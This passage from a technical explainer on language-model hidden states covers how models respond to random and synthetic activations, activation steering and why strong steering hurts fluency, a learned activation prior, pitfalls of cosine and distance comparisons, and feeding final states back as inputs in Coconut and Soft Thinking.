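The random vectors that lacked plateaus in Stefan Heimersheim's GPT-2 experiments had the same mean and covariance as real states. He also tried isotropic noise, which has the same variance in every direction, and the output was much less sensitive to it. This is probably because real states vary mostly along certain directions, and isotropic noise has only a small component along those.

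Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, tried to build better imitations of hidden states. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each hidden state from a few latents, so a new combination of latents might resemble a real state. One method replaced each latent in a real state with another that is active about as often, and kept the original weights. A more careful method also copied the angles between the strongest latent and the others.

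The researchers took 1,000 real states after the first layer, moved each towards a target, and recorded the distance at which the final hidden state changed fastest. For comparison, the original states had a typical length of 56. The last column of the table shows how much each set of distances differs from the set for real targets, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

| Target | Average distance at the fastest change | Difference from real targets |
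|---|---|---|
| Another real state | 20.6 | 0 |
| Gaussian with matched mean and covariance | 26.2 | 0.45 |
| Latents matched for rarity | 24.8 | 0.28 |
| Latents matched for rarity and angles | 21.7 | 0.11 |

The careful recipe came close to real states by this measure. But when the researchers started from synthetic states and moved away, the plateaus were weaker than around real states for both recipes. The model evidently responds to relationships among latents that neither recipe reproduces.

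The plateau test is also the more reliable of the two. Moving a state towards any target removes part of the original state, and Lee and Heimersheim found that this removal accounts for much of the effect. When they instead used the difference between two other vectors as the direction, real and covariance-matched vectors had almost the same effect on the output.

Their correction also changed how to interpret a puzzle about sparse autoencoders. As *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse* (2024) summarises it, patching in an autoencoder's reconstruction of a hidden state harms a model's predictions more than a random change of the same size. That comparison used isotropic noise. When Lee and Heimersheim used covariance-matched noise instead, the gap mostly closed and at layer 6 nearly disappeared, though the results varied between layers. So the reconstruction errors are probably no more unusual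 than other changes along directions in which real states vary.

### Asking a model to define a random point

One can also put a random vector where a word's embedding should go and prompt the model to define it. *Mapping the semantic void*, a 2023 blog post, did this with GPT-J, an open model with 4,096-dimensional embeddings. The prompt was "A typical definition of '…' is", with the random vector in place of the ellipsis.

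GPT-J answered fluently, but with a limited set of themes that depended on the vector's distance from the average embedding. At the average, it answered "a person who is not a member of a group". Most real embeddings lie at a distance of about 1. Between about 2 and 200, the answers often described small round objects or holes, and beyond 500 they were mostly about group membership again.

A follow-up post, *What's up with all the non-Mormons?*, ran the test on sixteen base models and found many of the same answers, including oddly specific ones about the clergy and the Church of England. When the prompt had nothing between the quotation marks, several models again gave similar definitions, and GPT-4's base model defined the empty string as a person who is not a member of the clergy.

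Much of the answer's fluency comes from the rest of the prompt. Every other word is intact, and the model can continue a dictionary entry plausibly even when the prompt doesn't identify the word being defined. A readable answer is therefore poor evidence that a random vector has a meaning of its own.

### Steered states match no prompt

Activation steering adds a vector v to hidden states with some strength α:

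h ← h + αv

A common way to get v is to average the hidden states over texts that show a trait, such as joy, and subtract the average over texts that don't. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* proves that the resulting states almost surely match no prompt. The proof extends the injectivity argument. For a steered prompt s and any candidate prompt s′, with the strength absorbed into v, it defines

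g(θ, v) = ‖r(s′; θ) − (r̃(s; θ) + v)‖²

where r̃(s; θ) is the state for s just before the model adds v. A match means g = 0. At v = 0, this is the function in the injectivity proof, so it isn't zero everywhere. The rest of that proof then carries over, and random weights with a random vector have zero probability of giving a match.

A second theorem covers vectors calculated from the model's own states, provided that each average includes at least two texts. This condition is necessary because, with one text a on the positive side and one text b on the negative side, v is r(a) − r(b), and adding it to the state of b gives exactly the state of a. A third theorem shows that if a vector is chosen to reach another prompt's state at one position, the states almost surely differ again at the next position.

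The researchers also ran SIPIT, the prompt-recovery algorithm, on three models with up to about one billion parameters. It recovered the prompts from ordinary states, but on steered states it found no match even for the first token. When the researchers accepted the nearest token at each position, the result was usually the original prompt, even with strong steering. So the steered states had moved away from their own prompt's states without coming close to those of another prompt of the same length.

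### Why the theorem says little about quality

A model with a fixed context window accepts a finite number of prompts, so the states they produce are isolated points in a continuous space, and almost every point in that space is unreachable. In exact arithmetic, the theorem applies equally to adding a vector of length 10^−30 to a state, which has no detectable effect on the output, and to adding one that turns the output into nonsense. It does not address whether the new state is close to a reachable one, nor does it account for rounding. In 16-bit arithmetic, adding a small enough vector leaves the state unchanged.

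The codes of a VAE are just as sparsely scattered in its latent space. MNIST's 60,000 training images each have a code mean, and a draw from N(0, I) almost surely misses all of them. The draw may still decode to a good digit, because the decoder was trained to rebuild images from noisy codes around each mean. It matters much more whether the later network has learned to handle the region around a sampled point than whether some input maps exactly to that point.

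Next-token training doesn't include such noisy states, but it can still make a model tolerate them as a by-product. Two signs of this are the plateaus around real states and the meaningful mixtures of word embeddings that Marro and colleagues found.

The design of the later layers can increase this tolerance. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) describes a transformer that passes its states through a sparse code and keeps only the strongest entries, which lets later layers discard stray components that steering introduces. In a steering test, its best concept score was about 0.23, against 0.18 for an ordinary transformer, and its text lost fluency much more gradually as the steering strength rose. Steering takes both models to states that no prompt produces, so unreachability can't explain this difference.

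### Why steering works

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed steering in a simplified model that has no layers after the steered state, uses no normalisation, and predicts its training data perfectly. Its logits are then the logarithms of the true probabilities, up to a constant. Averaging hidden states averages these logarithms, so steering changes the probability of each token z to

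p_α(z) proportional to p(z) · exp(α · M(z))

where M(z) is the average of ln p(z) over the texts with the trait minus its average over the texts without it. Steering therefore favours tokens that are more common in texts with the trait, and still uses the original probabilities, which depend on the prompt.

Suppose a model can continue a sentence with one of only three words: "ordinary" (M = 0), "nice" (M = 1), or "ecstatic" (M = 2).

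| Strength α | "ordinary" | "nice" | "ecstatic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 41% | 34% | 25% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 15% | 82% |
| 6 | 0.05% | 2.4% | 97.5% |

The probability of "nice" rises and then falls, because a token becomes more likely only while its M is above the current average. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens follow this pattern, and they observed it in real language models. They suggest that a useful range of strengths is where words related to the trait have become likely, but before a few of them dominate. The best strength depends on the prompt.

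The formula also predicts that the log of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities changes linearly with α. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities of matched whole answers, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review, in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The log of the ratio changed almost linearly at small steering strengths, but at larger strengths the curve bent and eventually flattened.

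The effects of steering are compatible with plateaus. Many plateau experiments change a single position in a random direction, whereas steering uses a direction with a known effect and often applies it at every position. The odds between two answers can also change modestly while the output as a whole changes little.

### Why strong steering damages fluency

In the three-word example, one cause of damage is that at α = 6 the model would output "ecstatic" almost regardless of whether it fits the sentence. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered real models at a strength of 200, the most probable tokens included "happiness" and "laughter" for joy and "algebra" and "geometric" for mathematics. In some cases punctuation became the most probable token instead, and the text degenerated.

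Normalisation contributes as well. If αv is three times as long as a hidden state and perpendicular to it, the original state supplies only about 32% of the length of the normalised vector. Two perpendicular states of equal length, scaled to length 1, start 1.41 apart. After this push and the same scaling, they are 0.45 apart. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as α grows without limit, the output of a transformer steered at every position approaches

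softmax(W_U · norm(v))

which doesn't depend on the prompt at all.

In the simplified model, the loss on ordinary text provably rises at first as α² times half the variance of M. Eleven language models showed the same U-shaped curve around α = 0. Any change to a perfectly trained model's predictions raises its loss on the original data, but its writing doesn't have to get worse. A model steered towards joy would predict neutral text less well even if its own sentences were flawless.

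Steering measurably damages the writing itself. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the average coherence score was 49.3 under steering and about 88 when the model was prompted for the behaviour instead. Relevance to the topic was 44.0 under steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompting methods. Steering matched or exceeded prompting at producing personality traits but did much worse at imitating public figures, which requires knowledge.

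Xu and colleagues attribute the loss of coherence mainly to states leaving the activation manifold. They assume that the later layers work less well as a state moves away from it, and describe the decline with the factor

D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)²/L)^(−p)

where α₀, L and p take separate values for positive and negative steering. Curves based on this factor explained more than 95% of the variation in most of their tests. However, each curve has at least eight adjustable numbers, and the researchers never measured how far the states were from the manifold. A smooth decline could equally come from a few tokens taking over.

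Wurgaft and colleagues found that steering along a fitted curve gives more natural outputs than steering in a straight line, which supports the manifold explanation. A more general test would be to return steered states to the region of real states and check whether fluency recovers. This requires a model of where that region is.

### A prior learned afterwards

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained such a model, the Generative Latent Prior, in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*. They ran Llama models with one and eight billion parameters on web text, collected one billion hidden states from a middle layer of each, and trained diffusion models on them. Each state came from a single token position, so the denoiser needs no attention and consists only of MLP layers.

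The method is flow matching, a form of diffusion that mixes data and noise in a straight line. After rescaling each coordinate to mean zero and variance one, training combines a real state z₀ with Gaussian noise ε at a random level t between 0 and 1:

z_t = (1 − t) · z₀ + t · ε

The denoiser learns to estimate the velocity u = ε − z₀. To generate a state, one draws z₁ from N(0, I) and moves from t = 1 to t = 0 in steps, where û is the denoiser's estimate and t′ the next, lower noise level:

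z_t′ = z_t + û · (t′ − t)

Drawing from N(0, I) is justified here because the denoiser has learned to turn such noise into hidden states. Plotted along the two directions in which states vary most, generated and real states looked much alike from about 20 steps on. For the Fréchet distances below, Luo and colleagues used 1,000 steps and compared 50,000 generated states with 50,000 real ones.

| States compared with real ones | Llama, 1 billion | Llama, 8 billion |
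|---|---|---|
| Other real states | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| Generative Latent Prior, largest version | 0.53 | 5.93 |
| Sparse-autoencoder reconstructions | 1.99 | 6.91 |

The prior did better than the sparse autoencoders even though it started from pure noise, while the autoencoders started from real states. On the larger Llama, its score was still more than twice that of real states. Larger priors improved the score on the smaller Llama, from 0.68 with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.53 with 3.3 billion, but the best prior has more parameters than that Llama.

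The Fréchet distance compares only means and covariances, so a Gaussian matched on both would score about as well as real states. Yet Heimersheim's experiments showed that GPT-2 responds differently to such vectors than to real ones. A low score is therefore necessary but not enough to show that the language model can use the samples.

In another test, Luo and colleagues measured the effect on the language model directly. They mixed real states with an equal amount of noise (t = 0.5), denoised them in 20 steps, and patched the results into the model at every ordinary token position. This raised the eight-billion-parameter model's loss by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. These increases mean the correct next token became about 5% and 18% less likely on average, respectively.

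That much noise leaves at most half a bit of information per number, or 2,048 bits for a state of 4,096 numbers. The denoiser has to fill in the rest using what it has learned about typical states, but the noisy input still carries a lot of information about the original. The result shows that the prior can restore real states accurately, which is easier than generating usable new ones.

### Repairing steered states

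The same procedure can repair a steered state. One adds the steering vector, mixes in noise up to t = 0.5, and denoises. In the two-point dataset, suppose steering moves a state from −1 to 3, far past the real value of +1. Halving this state and adding half a unit of noise gives a positive number in more than 99% of cases, and a perfect denoiser turns every positive number into +1. The repair removes the overshoot but keeps the intended change of sign. A state pushed only from −1 to −0.6 would usually return to −1.

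Luo and colleagues tested the repair on 500 directions from a sparse autoencoder, on three personality traits, and on positive sentiment. Another language model scored the text for fluency and for the presence of the concept. Weaker steering would also improve fluency, so texts should be compared at equal concept strength. In that comparison, the repair improved fluency in all three settings. In one example, steering towards scientific testing methods made the model repeat a phrase about determining a method. With the repair, it wrote an ordinary sentence about official testing methods.

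The gains were largest when the steering vector was at least as long as a typical hidden state, and priors trained with more computation gave better results. These results are good evidence that leaving the region of real states causes part of the damage, because the denoiser has no information about the prompt or the quality of the text. The repaired states almost surely still match no prompt, since they depend on continuous random noise. They work better because they resemble the states the later layers were trained to process.

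Luo and colleagues trained the Generative Latent Prior separately, after the language model was finished, much as developers of image generators train a second model on an autoencoder's codes. But a sample from the prior represents only one position in one layer, while a sample in an image generator represents a whole picture. Sampling each position of a text separately would ignore how the positions depend on each other, and Luo and colleagues list modelling several tokens together as future work.

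Their prior also provides no way to specify what kind of state to produce. *UniSteer* (2026) adds this with a flow-matching model that moves hidden states towards a behaviour described in ordinary language.

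## Do distances and maps of hidden states show similarity of meaning?

Distances between hidden states carry some information about meaning, but they can be badly misleading if they aren't checked against the model's behaviour. Next-token training leaves the scale of some coordinates arbitrary, hidden states often point in nearly the same direction, and one very large coordinate can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. Two-dimensional maps have the same problems and also leave out nearly all the dimensions.

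Most comparisons use either the Euclidean distance ‖x − y‖ or the cosine similarity, which is x · y divided by the product of the two lengths. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

### Rescaling a coordinate without changing a prediction

If we multiply the first coordinate's gain in the final normalisation by 10 and divide the matching column of the unembedding matrix by 10, the model makes exactly the same predictions for every prompt. The two changes cancel because each logit is a sum of coordinates times weights.

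The cosines do change. Two normalised states (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. After the rescaling they are (10, 1) and (10, −1), and their cosine is

(100 − 1) / (100 + 1) = 0.98

The two prompts now look almost identical, although the model treats them exactly as before. The next-token loss is the same for both versions, so it can't favour either.

This example needs separate embedding and unembedding matrices, because with weight tying the change would also alter the input embeddings. The same method works on the normalised copy that each layer reads, but not on the raw residual stream, where enlarging one coordinate would change the length that the next normalisation divides by. We can still rotate the raw stream, but that leaves all distances and cosines the same. Even so, raw distances need not reflect what the layers use, since each layer applies gains and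 weights that can amplify one coordinate and ignore another.

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) shows that this freedom can make cosines arbitrary in matrix factorisation, where the loss depends only on dot products between learned vectors. A reply, *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026), attributes this problem to the training objective, not the cosine. If training keeps every vector at length 1, a single coordinate can't be rescaled without violating that constraint. Sentence-embedding models trained on cosine similarity are similarly protected, because rescaling a coordinate would change their loss.

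Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, applied an invertible linear map to the hidden vectors of two small image classifiers and its inverse to the next weights. The predictions stayed the same, but the cosines between hidden vectors shifted by 0.13 on average in one network and 0.05 in the other. In both networks, the lists of ten nearest neighbours before and after the change had an overlap score of 0.72. This score divides the number of neighbours on both lists by the number on at least one, so 0.72 means that about eight of the ten neighbours stayed the same. Cain instead takes it to mean that about 28% of the neighbours changed.

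A VAE's prior fixes the scale of the codes. In the two-point example with σ = 0.5, multiplying the code means and the noise by 10 would let a suitably adjusted decoder produce the same outputs, but the KL term would rise from 0.82 to about 60 nats per point. The prior does not fix the rotation, because rotating N(0, I) leaves it unchanged.

### Crowded states and very large coordinates

In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) measured the cosine between random pairs of hidden states in 21 language models. At the layers where languages appeared most mixed, the average ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 across models. It was 0.99 for Qwen3-8B, so two prompts whose hidden states had a cosine of 0.95 at that layer would be less alike than a typical random pair. Researchers had already described this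 crowding, called anisotropy, in models such as GPT-2 in 2019.

A large component that all states share is enough to make the cosines between them high. Suppose every state is the sum of one common vector of length 10 and an individual part of length 1, perpendicular to the common vector. Two states with opposite individual parts have a cosine of 0.98, and two with identical parts have a cosine of 1. All other pairs fall between these values, and their order is preserved. Subtracting the average state restores the full range. Euclidean distances don't have this particular problem, because subtracting one state from another cancels the common vector.

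Individual coordinates can also be extremely large. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that 20 of 24 recent models had coordinates above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same hidden state. The largest value in the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B was 696,320, in a state with a median of 31. Four Qwen3.5 models peaked only in the hundreds, so model size alone doesn't determine how extreme the values become.

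In Qwen3-8B, the largest value was 17,664 and the median in the same state was 3.14. If the other 4,095 coordinates are about as large as the median, they contribute roughly 0.01% of the squared length. Two states that share the large coordinate then have a cosine similarity above 0.999, however much their other coordinates differ.

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes that these values usually occur at a single token position and hardly change between inputs. They influence how later positions distribute their attention, and removing them can make the model worse. A coordinate can therefore be important to the model yet carry almost no information about the text's meaning. Many researchers leave out the first token, where the largest values often occur, when comparing hidden states.

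### Coordinates favoured by the optimiser

If training treated all directions alike, each feature of the text would spread over many coordinates, and no single coordinate would stand out. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tested this on a model with 200 million parameters by measuring kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when a few values are extreme. The coordinates of the hidden states had a kurtosis far above 3, which fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

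They then trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the ordinary one, but their residual streams had no favoured coordinates. Evidently the preference is a side effect of training, and the model doesn't need it. The researchers suspected Adam, the usual optimiser, because it scales the update of each weight separately. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, compared identical small models trained with Adam and with plain gradient descent with momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) exceeded 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* also mentions a larger model (1.4 billion parameters) whose developers replaced Adam and avoided the usual outliers.

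In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found a weaker preference in ordinary coordinates. They matched each coordinate of one model with the most similar coordinate of another and measured how well the pairs agreed on new sentences. Across 12 pairs of models, the average correlation was 0.27 with the original coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was small but had the same sign in every pair of models. The best rotation they could find gave much better matches than the original coordinates, so most of the shared structure does not line up with single coordinates. In a separate test on five model sizes, the advantage of the original coordinates was near zero before training and grew during it.

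Rotation doesn't change Euclidean distances or cosines, so favoured coordinates alone don't distort them. Favoured coordinates do affect methods that treat coordinates separately, such as summing absolute differences or rescaling each coordinate to the same variance. These methods can give different results for two models that differ only by a rotation.

### Measuring a step by its effect

The pullback metric avoids the problem of arbitrary scale by measuring a small step in a space by how much it changes the network's output. If J is the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes, then a small step δ moves the output by about Jδ. The length of the step is therefore

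‖Jδ‖ = √(δᵀ JᵀJ δ)

The distance between two points is the length of the shortest path between them, found by adding up small steps. If someone multiplies a coordinate by 10 and adjusts the later weights to compensate, steps along that coordinate become ten times as long but the slope becomes one-tenth as large, so the measured length stays the same.

Researchers developed this approach for generative models because straight-line distance can mislead in their code spaces too. In the two-point VAE with σ = 0.3, the codes 0.5 and 1 are 0.5 apart but decode to almost the same number. The codes −0.2 and 0.2 are only 0.4 apart, yet their outputs differ by 1.95. *Metrics for Deep Generative Models* (2017) points out that separate classes of data can lie side by side in the code space, with a rapid change at the border. The prior contributes by pulling all the codes into one region, which helps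 sampling but removes the gaps between classes.

Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017), in *Latent Space Oddity*, tested whether pullback distance helps group handwritten digits. They trained a VAE on three digits at a time and clustered the codes without using the labels. For the digits 0, 1 and 2, the clustering score rose from 77.6% with straight-line distance to 94.3% with pullback distance. For 5, 6 and 9, it rose from 64.9% to 81.1%. To get useful distances, they had to modify the decoder so that its uncertainty was high far from the training data, which lengthens paths through empty regions.

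The correction is sometimes small. *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (2017) found little curvature in VAEs trained on photographs of faces and house numbers, so straight lines were close to the shortest paths. That may be one reason simple interpolation between images often looks good.

For a language model, the natural output to measure is the next-token distribution. The KL divergence between the distributions before and after a small step is approximately

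KL ≈ ½ δᵀ Jᵀ H J δ

J describes how the remaining layers change the final normalised state, and H is the covariance of the unembedding vectors, weighted by the model's token probabilities. With only two possible tokens, a step changes the prediction only if it changes the gap between their logits. Changing that gap by 0.1 gives a KL divergence of about 0.00125 nats when the tokens are equally likely, but only about 0.00005 nats when one has a probability of 99%. The same step can therefore have different lengths at different hidden states.

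*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) computed this metric for hidden states in GPT-2 Small. Its effective rank, roughly the number of directions that matter, was between 2% and 17% of the 768 dimensions, depending on the layer. The paper also reports that the metric differs by more than 97% from any version of ordinary distance. This largely restates the first finding, since a metric that counted 5% of directions equally and ignored the rest would differ by 97.5%. In the early and middle layers of two models with eight billion parameters, the effective rank was below 0.2% of the 4,096 dimensions, or about eight directions, but that figure comes from an approximation that kept only 50 directions.

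In *Prompt Geometry*, Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026) tested whether such distances predict behaviour, using input embeddings instead of later hidden states. They took 200 messages to a fictional bank and made 50 versions of each by replacing one token. For every pair of versions, they compared the distance between the embeddings with the change in the next-token distribution. The table gives the average rank correlation between these two measures within a message's versions, where 1 means that both put the pairs in the same order.

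| Distance | Qwen3-0.6B | GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Cosine | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Pullback, at one prompt | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Pullback, average of both prompts | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Pullback, added up along the straight path | 0.84 | 0.91 |

The test was hard for Euclidean distance because the replacement tokens were all close neighbours of the originals, and the versions were nearly the same distance apart. The best pullback result is less surprising than it looks, because adding up the output's movement along the whole path comes close to measuring the change directly. It also takes more computation than running both prompts. A more useful test ranks the replacements using only the original message. In that test, the pullback distance did about as well as Euclidean distance on Qwen3-0.6B (correlations of 0.22 and 0.21) and better on GPT-2 Small (0.35 and 0.06).

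The pullback distance also does not measure similarity of meaning. Nikolaou and colleagues' prompts about the quick brown fox contained unrelated passages but all led to "dog". If the model is nearly certain of that word each time, the pullback distance between the prompts can be close to zero even though their texts have little in common. Including more of the model's later output would help, but someone still has to choose which output to include.

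### What a two-dimensional map can show

Many maps of hidden states use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the states vary most, and plot the states along the first two. This projection can shorten the distance between two states but never lengthen it, so states that are far apart on the map are at least that far apart in the full space. States that overlap on the map may still be far apart in the dimensions left out. Rescaling can also change the map, because multiplying a coordinate by 10 multiplies its variance by 100 and may make it the main axis.

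In the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, for example, Holmström and colleagues found that two directions contained 98% of the variance of hidden states from text in ten languages. A classifier that used only those two directions could not identify the language better than chance, while one that used the remaining directions was right 96–99% of the time. The information about language lay almost entirely in the last 2% of the variance, so someone looking at a map of the two directions could wrongly conclude that the hidden states no longer differed by language.

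The predicted word can also be hard to find on a map of hidden states. In a 2026 post, Guda reports that the directions of greatest variance lie about 84–87 degrees from the unembedding vector of the token that the model predicts. He also found that prompts from the same group were usually more similar than others in the high-variance directions but less similar in the rest. Part of this reversal may be arithmetic, because removing what a group has in common leaves remainders that tend to cancel, which makes them slightly dissimilar. Still, which prompts count as neighbours clearly depends on which directions one keeps.

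UMAP, another popular method, distorts distances to keep neighbours together, so even large gaps on its maps need not mean large distances in the original space. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, an ICLR blog post, applied it to the outputs of attention and MLP layers in GPT-2 and LLaMA. The two kinds of output formed separate regions in every run, and PCA showed the same separation, which makes the pattern credible. But some runs also had stray points, and on one map two of these nearly overlapped although their cosine similarity was only about 0.08.

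A pattern on a map is best treated as a hypothesis to test on the model. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) tested such patterns by moving activations to other parts of a low-dimensional map and following what happened in later layers. The paper cautions that these large moves may not show how a model responds to subtler changes.

### When distances are informative

The rescaling argument shows that distances could mislead without affecting the loss, not that they always do. A model's starting weights, optimiser and any penalty on large weights also influence its geometry, and they may make it useful for judging similarity of meaning.

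Linear probes often recover language, grammar or facts from hidden states, but this is only indirect evidence about distances. If a coordinate is multiplied by 10, dividing the probe's weight for that coordinate by 10 leaves its output unchanged, and the same is true of the unembedding. A probe can therefore succeed even where nearest neighbours are misleading.

Holmström and colleagues took hidden states from ten languages, found each state's five nearest neighbours in the full space, and scored how thoroughly the languages mixed. They then fine-tuned the models on English tasks and tested them in the other languages. Across the 21 models, the mixing score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with performance in those languages, and the relationship also held among models of the same family. A score based on the overall pattern of distances had a correlation of only 0.14. Subtracting the average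 state changed the mixing score by only 0.003 on average, so crowding had hardly affected the neighbours. Nearest neighbours can therefore carry information about behaviour even in models whose raw cosines are almost all close to 1. Better multilingual training data could improve both mixing and performance, so the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other.

Search engines that compare sentence embeddings also rely on distances, but a contrastive loss has trained those distances for that purpose. For ordinary hidden states, one can at least compare each cosine similarity with the average for random pairs from the same layer. Cain also discusses whitening, which rescales the states so that they have the same variance in every direction. The resulting distances don't depend on the scale that training produced. However, whitening enlarges the variation in directions where the states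 barely vary, whether or not the model uses those directions.

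## What happens when a model's last hidden state is fed back as its next input?

A language model can take its own last hidden state as its next input, because hidden states and token embeddings have the same length. But ordinary training never uses these vectors as inputs, and a model usually needs further training to benefit from them. Some models trained this way reach an answer in fewer steps than written reasoning takes. In several tests, however, the contents of the fed-back vectors hardly affected the answers.

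In an ordinary model, the last hidden state affects later positions only through the chosen token, which carries a tiny fraction of the information the state could hold. In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model solves a problem by writing out intermediate steps, and every step is subject to this limit. The method avoids the limit by feeding the state itself, called a continuous thought, directly back in as the next input.

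### How Coconut works

The best-known method is Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. It differs from ordinary generation in one step:

ordinary generation: next input = embedding of the token picked from softmax(W_U · h_t)

latent mode: next input = h_t

The vector h_t is the final hidden state at position t, after the last normalisation. For example, a puzzle might state that Rex is a dax, that each dax is a wug and a zug, and that each wug is a blicket, then ask whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. The software adds a marker that starts latent mode, in which each h_t becomes the input at position t+1, beginning with the final state at the marker. After a fixed number of vectors, a second marker ends latent mode and the model writes "blicket". Attention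 works as usual throughout, so the model can still attend to the whole question.

Training starts from complete written solutions. In the first stage, one or two vectors replace the first written step. In the next stage, vectors replace the first two steps, and so on until no written reasoning remains. The loss covers only the text after the vectors, so a vector only has to help the model predict that text and doesn't have to encode the step it replaced.

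Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, and on ProsQA, a set of puzzles like the one about Rex but with more branches. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Answer only, no reasoning | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4 | 76.1 |
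| Same stages, a fixed "pause" token in place of each vector | 24.1 | 96.6 |
| Same stages, nothing in place of the written steps | 21.6 | 95.5 |

Coconut needed about a third as many steps as written reasoning on both tasks. On arithmetic, it was less accurate than written reasoning but ten points more accurate than the pause tokens, so the vectors helped. On ProsQA, a pause token that is the same for every puzzle did almost as well as the vectors, so Coconut's large advantage over written reasoning on that task came mostly from the training schedule.

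Hao and colleagues nevertheless interpreted the vectors as a search through several branches at once. They made the model resume writing after one or two vectors and recorded the probability of each concept it might name next. In one puzzle, the most probable concept after the first vector was "lempus", at 0.33. After the second, it was "rorpus", at 0.87, which is on a different branch. The model had apparently kept that branch open, which would have been hard if it had already written "lempus".

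### Why a final state is an unusual input

Next-token training shapes final states to predict tokens and input embeddings to represent them. The embedding of "dog" is a single fixed vector, but the final states that predict "dog" vary with the prompt, as the quick brown fox experiment showed. Each of those states must also give suitable probabilities to every other token.

The two kinds of vector can also differ greatly in length. Most of GPT-J's embeddings are a distance of about 1 from their average, whereas a normalised state with the same number of dimensions has a length of 64 before the learned gain and offset. A layer that adds a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns a stream of length 1 by 45 degrees, but it turns a stream of length 64 by less than one degree, so the early layers hardly affect the result.

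*DiscoLoop* (2026) identifies a mismatch of this kind as a dominant cause of poor generalisation in looped transformers, which send the hidden states of all positions through the same layers repeatedly. Suppose such a model must combine "Ann's boss is Bob" with "Bob's town is York". After the first pass, the state should represent Bob in a form the layers can use to look up his town in the second. If Bob was never an intermediate answer in training, nothing has pushed that state towards Bob's embedding. The proposed design reads off the probable token after each pass and adds its embedding to the stream, at a strength the model learns to adjust.

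A different remedy needs no training. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, multiply each final state by a matrix before feeding it back:

next input = h_t · W_a, with W_a ≈ W_U⁺ · E

E is the embedding matrix, and W_U⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the unembedding matrix. The matrix computed from them maps each token's output vector as close as possible, by squared error, to that token's input embedding. With weight tying, the two vectors are already identical, so the formula gives a matrix that changes nothing, and any mismatch remains.

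Teams of unmodified Qwen3 and Llama 3 models did well with this method. On easy science questions, four Qwen3-4B agents scored 98.6%, compared with 96.4% when they exchanged text, which took about four times as many tokens. However, each agent also passes on its key-value cache, which contains the question and the agent's instructions, and the last agent writes its answer in ordinary text. The scores therefore show that the fed-back states did no serious harm, but they don't measure how much those states helped.

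### Averages of embeddings

Soft Thinking, another method from 2025 that needs no training, avoids final states altogether. It feeds back an average of all the token embeddings, weighted by the model's own probabilities:

next input = Σ p(v) · e_v

where e_v is the embedding of token v. The result is made of familiar vectors, and it should let the model keep several candidate tokens in play.

In practice, the mixture is usually close to a single token's embedding. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, ran the method on QwQ-32B, a model trained for reasoning. The average uncertainty in the weights was 0.18 nats, about the same as a split of 96% to 4% between two tokens. Replacing a mixture with the embedding of its most probable token barely changed the hidden states. Where the weights were more spread out, they were often split between punctuation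 marks or prepositions, so those mixtures did not represent alternative lines of reasoning.

Even a well-balanced mixture usually collapses inside a trained model. In *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, Backour (2026) mixed the embeddings of three things with different colours, such as blood, grass and sky, in proportions of 50%, 25% and 25%, and asked what colour the result was. On average, the model gave the first thing's colour a probability of 99.5%.

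Backour also measured how far the final state moved as the proportions of a two-word mixture changed. A score of 1 means the state moved in proportion to the change, and 0 means it switched suddenly at the halfway point. Qwen3.5 models scored 0.63 with 0.8 billion parameters and 0.13 with 27 billion, while versions with random weights scored 0.82 and 0.61. The plateaus between hidden states similarly grew sharper with training and model size. Marro and colleagues found mixtures that models treated as meaningful, but a mixture can have its own meaning without preserving the proportions that went into it.

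Feeding the result back adds a separate problem, which would remain even if the layers preserved mixtures perfectly. Suppose the input contains token A with weight w and token B with weight 1 − w, and let u = 2w − 1, so that u runs from −1 for pure B to +1 for pure A. If the logits change linearly with w, the next value is

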